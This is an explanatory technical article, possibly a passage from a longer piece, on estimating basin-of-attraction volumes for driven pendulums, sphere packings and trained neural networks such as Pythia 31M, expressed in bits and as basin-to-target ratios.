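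Suppose 25 steps lead from the ball to a region 2⁵⁰ times as large, with each step multiplying the volume by four. Estimating each factor from about 15,600 independent points, or 390,000 in total, gives a total error of 0.1 bits. Measuring a basin of probability 2⁻⁵⁰ equally well by direct sampling would take 2.3 × 10¹⁷ runs. In practice, the points on a random walk aren't independent, so more are needed. Each step of the walk also requires following the energy downhill again, which typically takes hundreds of energy calculations.

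Sampling points at random from larger and larger balls around the packing is simpler than using a random walk, but it fails when the space has many dimensions. In disordered packings of 32 spheres, Martiniani and colleagues found that only about one point in 10³⁰ belongs to the basin at the distances where most of its volume lies. A random walk can still explore these regions because each small step starts from a point already inside the basin.

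Casiulis and Martiniani (2022), in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, tested the two approaches on hypercubes, whose exact volumes are easy to calculate. Direct sampling with 100 million random points from a surrounding ball found essentially no volume by 30 dimensions. The random walks had an error below 10%, or about 0.14 bits, even in 500 dimensions. Xu and colleagues checked their method on real basins in packings of 8 to 16 disks, systems small enough that up to 100 million random starts found essentially every packing. The two methods gave closely matching volumes.

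### Pressure and the number of packings

An earlier study, *Turning intractable counting into sampling* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2015), applied the free-energy method to three-dimensional packings of 24 to 128 spheres. It measured about 1,000 basins for each system size, and each basin took 10 to 300 hours of computing.

The researchers estimate the number of packings by dividing the volume of the accessible space, which the basins fill, by the average volume of a basin. But random starts find large basins more often than small ones, so a plain average over the basins found is too high. Suppose there are only two basins, with ¾ and ¼ of the space. The average share over many random starts is ⅝, which suggests 1.6 basins. Averaging the reciprocals of the shares instead gives ¾ × 4/3 + ¼ × 4 = 2, the right answer. In larger systems, most basins are too small for random starts to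 find, so the researchers fit a curve to the sizes they measure and extrapolate. The number of packings is therefore less certain than the volume of any one basin.

For the small disk systems, Xu and colleagues found that the natural logarithm of the number of packings is about 0.83N − 2.48, where N is the number of disks. For 16 disks, this gives about 49,000 packings. Martiniani and colleagues mention 10²⁵⁰ as an example of the number of packings in earlier two-dimensional work, which went up to 128 disks. With that many packings, the average basin would fill 1/10²⁵⁰ of the accessible space, so selecting a starting point in it would take 830 bits.

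They also found a surprisingly strong relation between the pressure P of a packing and the volume v of its basin:

−ln v = (N ÷ κ) × ln P + C(N)

Here κ is a fitted constant, and C(N) depends only on the number of spheres. Packings at higher pressure have smaller basins. Each doubling of the pressure adds N ÷ κ bits to the number needed to pick a start in the basin, so it adds four times as many bits for 128 spheres as for 32. Once the relation is fitted, one run is enough for a rough estimate of the basin's size, because the final pressure can be used instead of runs from other starts.

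For 64 disks, Casiulis and Martiniani show that the effect of pressure on basin size weakens as the density falls towards the point where the packing stops being rigid, and disappears there. *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture* (2016) also reports that all packings are equally likely at this point. In the experiment with 67 spheres, energy was a much poorer guide to basin size than pressure. Hagh and colleagues found only a slight tendency for lower-energy packings to have larger basins, and the packing with the third-lowest energy appeared only once in two billion runs.

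Basin volumes also depend on the method used to minimize the energy. Fast methods take long steps, which can carry the system across a boundary into a different basin. Strictly speaking, a fast method is a different dynamical system with its own basins. Xu and colleagues got very similar volumes from three methods for 8 disks. But *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal* (2024) reports that CVODE, a program that follows the path of descent closely, produced jammed packings more often than fast optimizers at every density.

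### The volume around a trained network

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The network's configuration space therefore has one dimension per weight. Real training runs start from random weights, so the distribution of those initial weights is a natural baseline.

Near a minimum, the loss often looks roughly like a bowl. The Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives, describes the bowl's curvature. *Hessian and Basin volume*, an introductory post, uses it to estimate a volume. Let xᵢ be the distance from the minimum along the i-th principal direction of the bowl, and λᵢ the curvature in that direction:

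increase in loss ≈ ½ × (λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … + λₙxₙ²)

The loss rises by a threshold T at a distance of √(2T ÷ λᵢ), so the weights below the threshold form an ellipsoid:

volume ≈ Vₙ × (2T)^(n/2) ÷ √(λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ)

Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The product of the curvatures is the determinant of the Hessian.

If the loss is flat in even one direction, the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. Flat directions are common because different weights can produce the same behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that multiplying one layer by some factor and dividing the next layer by it can leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

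One solution, which *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) uses, is to leave the zeros out of the product. This gives the volume of a cross-section whose dimension depends on the number of flat directions, so volumes around minima with different numbers of flat directions can't be compared, just as an area can't be compared with a volume. *Hessian and Basin volume* instead adds to every curvature a positive constant based on the spread of the initial weights and any penalty for large weights during training.

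Using the initialization distribution as the measure also keeps the answer finite. Suppose the loss is x₁² + x₂², a third weight has no effect, and the threshold is 0.01. The region below the threshold is an infinitely long cylinder of radius 0.1. If the initial weights follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a random start lands in the cylinder with probability of about 0.5%, which corresponds to 7.6 bits. The third weight adds no bits because the cylinder includes every value of it.

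Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate such probabilities without assuming that the basin is a perfect bowl. They move from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's behaviour has changed by more than a set amount. They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into a volume, weighted by the initialization distribution.

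The basic version of this method nearly always gives a volume that is far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 in half of its dimensions and 100 in the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10. But a random direction has components in every dimension, and the short dimensions limit how far it extends, so a typical measurement gives a radius of about 1.4. This underestimates the volume by about 2.8 bits per dimension, which would be about 13,600 bits for a network with 4,810 weights, the size of the smallest one tested. Directions along the longest axes would correct the average, but they are too rare to appear in a realistic sample.

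Scherlis and Belrose therefore choose flatter directions more often and correct for this when they average. For larger networks, they identify these directions from records that the training algorithm Adam already keeps. The corrected estimates are larger, and therefore more accurate, because the method is very unlikely to overestimate a volume by much. They still don't know how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

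Searching along straight lines also misses some of the weights that count as successes. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and the product of the weights should be 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, ¼) are equally good, but halfway between them the product is about 1.56, so a search from the first pair would stop before it reached the second.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability that random initial weights for Pythia 31M, a small language model, would already behave like the trained model. They allow an average Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits, between the outputs of the two networks. Their estimate is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight.

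This number depends heavily on the tolerance. The volume estimates for Pythia shrink at about the rate expected for a bowl with no flat directions, so halving the tolerance adds half a bit per weight, or about 15 million bits in total. *From Global to Local* (2025) describes the general case, where the volume near a minimum shrinks as a power of the tolerance. The exponent is called the local learning coefficient, and each halving adds approximately that many bits. The coefficient is half the number of weights for a bowl with no flat directions, and smaller if some directions are flat.

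*Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) uses local entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight settings at a fixed distance from the trained weights, counting lower-loss settings more heavily. Local entropy measures neither basin size nor target size, because it covers only one distance and has no sharp cutoff for success.

### From one volume to a ratio

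Physicists who measure a basin usually report its volume or probability, which gives the bits needed to start in the basin but not the basin ratio. Studies of trained networks often use the word "basin" too, but most measure the region where the network already performs well. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish this region from the much larger set of weights from which training would lead to it. Their figure of 1.2 billion bits therefore estimates log₂ [1 ÷ m(T)], the whole-space count.

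| System | What researchers estimated | What the basin ratio still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Driven pendulum | Probability of each basin | Probability of a region around the attractor, with a stated tolerance |
| Sphere packings | Volume of each basin | Volume of a region around the packing, with a stated tolerance |
| Pythia 31M | Probability of the region within the tolerance | Probability that training ends in that region |

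The missing target size is easy to calculate for the pendulum. Schultz and colleagues drew its starting angles from a full circle and its starting speeds from an interval of length 6, which gives a rectangle of area 12π. Each of the four main attractors repeats once per driving cycle, so it is at the same point in this space at the start of every cycle. If success means being within 0.01 of that point, the target is a disc that fills 1/120,000 of the rectangle, or 16.9 bits. If a quarter of all starts lead to that attractor, starting in its basin accounts for 2 of those bits, and the log ratio of basin to target is the remaining 14.9. Halving the tolerance would add 2 bits, far more than the sampling error of 0.08 bits from 1,000 runs.

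For packings, the free-energy method already provides a possible target, the small ball inside the basin. The product of the ratios in step 6 is the volume of the basin divided by the volume of the ball, so its base-2 logarithm is the basin ratio for that target. A packing of 32 spheres has 93 dimensions once its centre of mass is fixed, so halving the ball's radius adds 93 bits to the basin ratio. The starting cost alone does not determine this ratio. For example, a basin that is a 100-dimensional cube filling the whole space has a starting cost of zero, but its basin ratio is 232 bits if the target is the largest ball that fits inside.

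For neural networks, Scherlis and Belrose write the log probability that training ends in a given region as the sum of two terms. The first is the log of the region's probability at initialization. The second is the log of the factor by which training raises that probability, a factor they call the mean density. With base-2 logs, the second term equals the basin ratio.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) shows how to measure the probability that training ends in a region. The researchers trained between 10,000 and a million small networks from random starts and counted how often each function appeared, treating two networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on a test set. Suppose one function appears in 1% of the trained networks but in only 1 in 2⁴⁰ random ones. Its basin is then 6.6 bits smaller than the whole space and its target is 40 bits smaller, so the log ratio of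 basin to target is 33.4 bits.

Networks that fit their training data equally well can have very different basin ratios. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They steered a random walk away from accuracy levels it had already visited often, until it had visited all levels about equally. The corrections needed to do this show the relative volume at each level. Each run took up to 645 hours.

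When the smallest of these networks had to fit 30 images of handwritten digits, most of the weight settings that fit them classified about 28.5% of new images correctly. Gradient descent found settings that classified 58.7% correctly. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. Training therefore reaches the more accurate networks more often than expected from their volume alone, so they have a higher basin ratio than typical networks that also fit the data. Relative volumes are enough for this comparison, but they don't give the basin ratio of either group.

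For Pythia 31M, nobody has measured how often training from new random weights would end within 0.01 nats of the same model. But the basin ratio can't be higher than the whole-space count, which the sampling method tends to overestimate, so the ratio is almost certainly at most 1.2 billion bits. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating the missing probability by measuring the region of initial weights that leads to a given trained behaviour, but leave this for future work.
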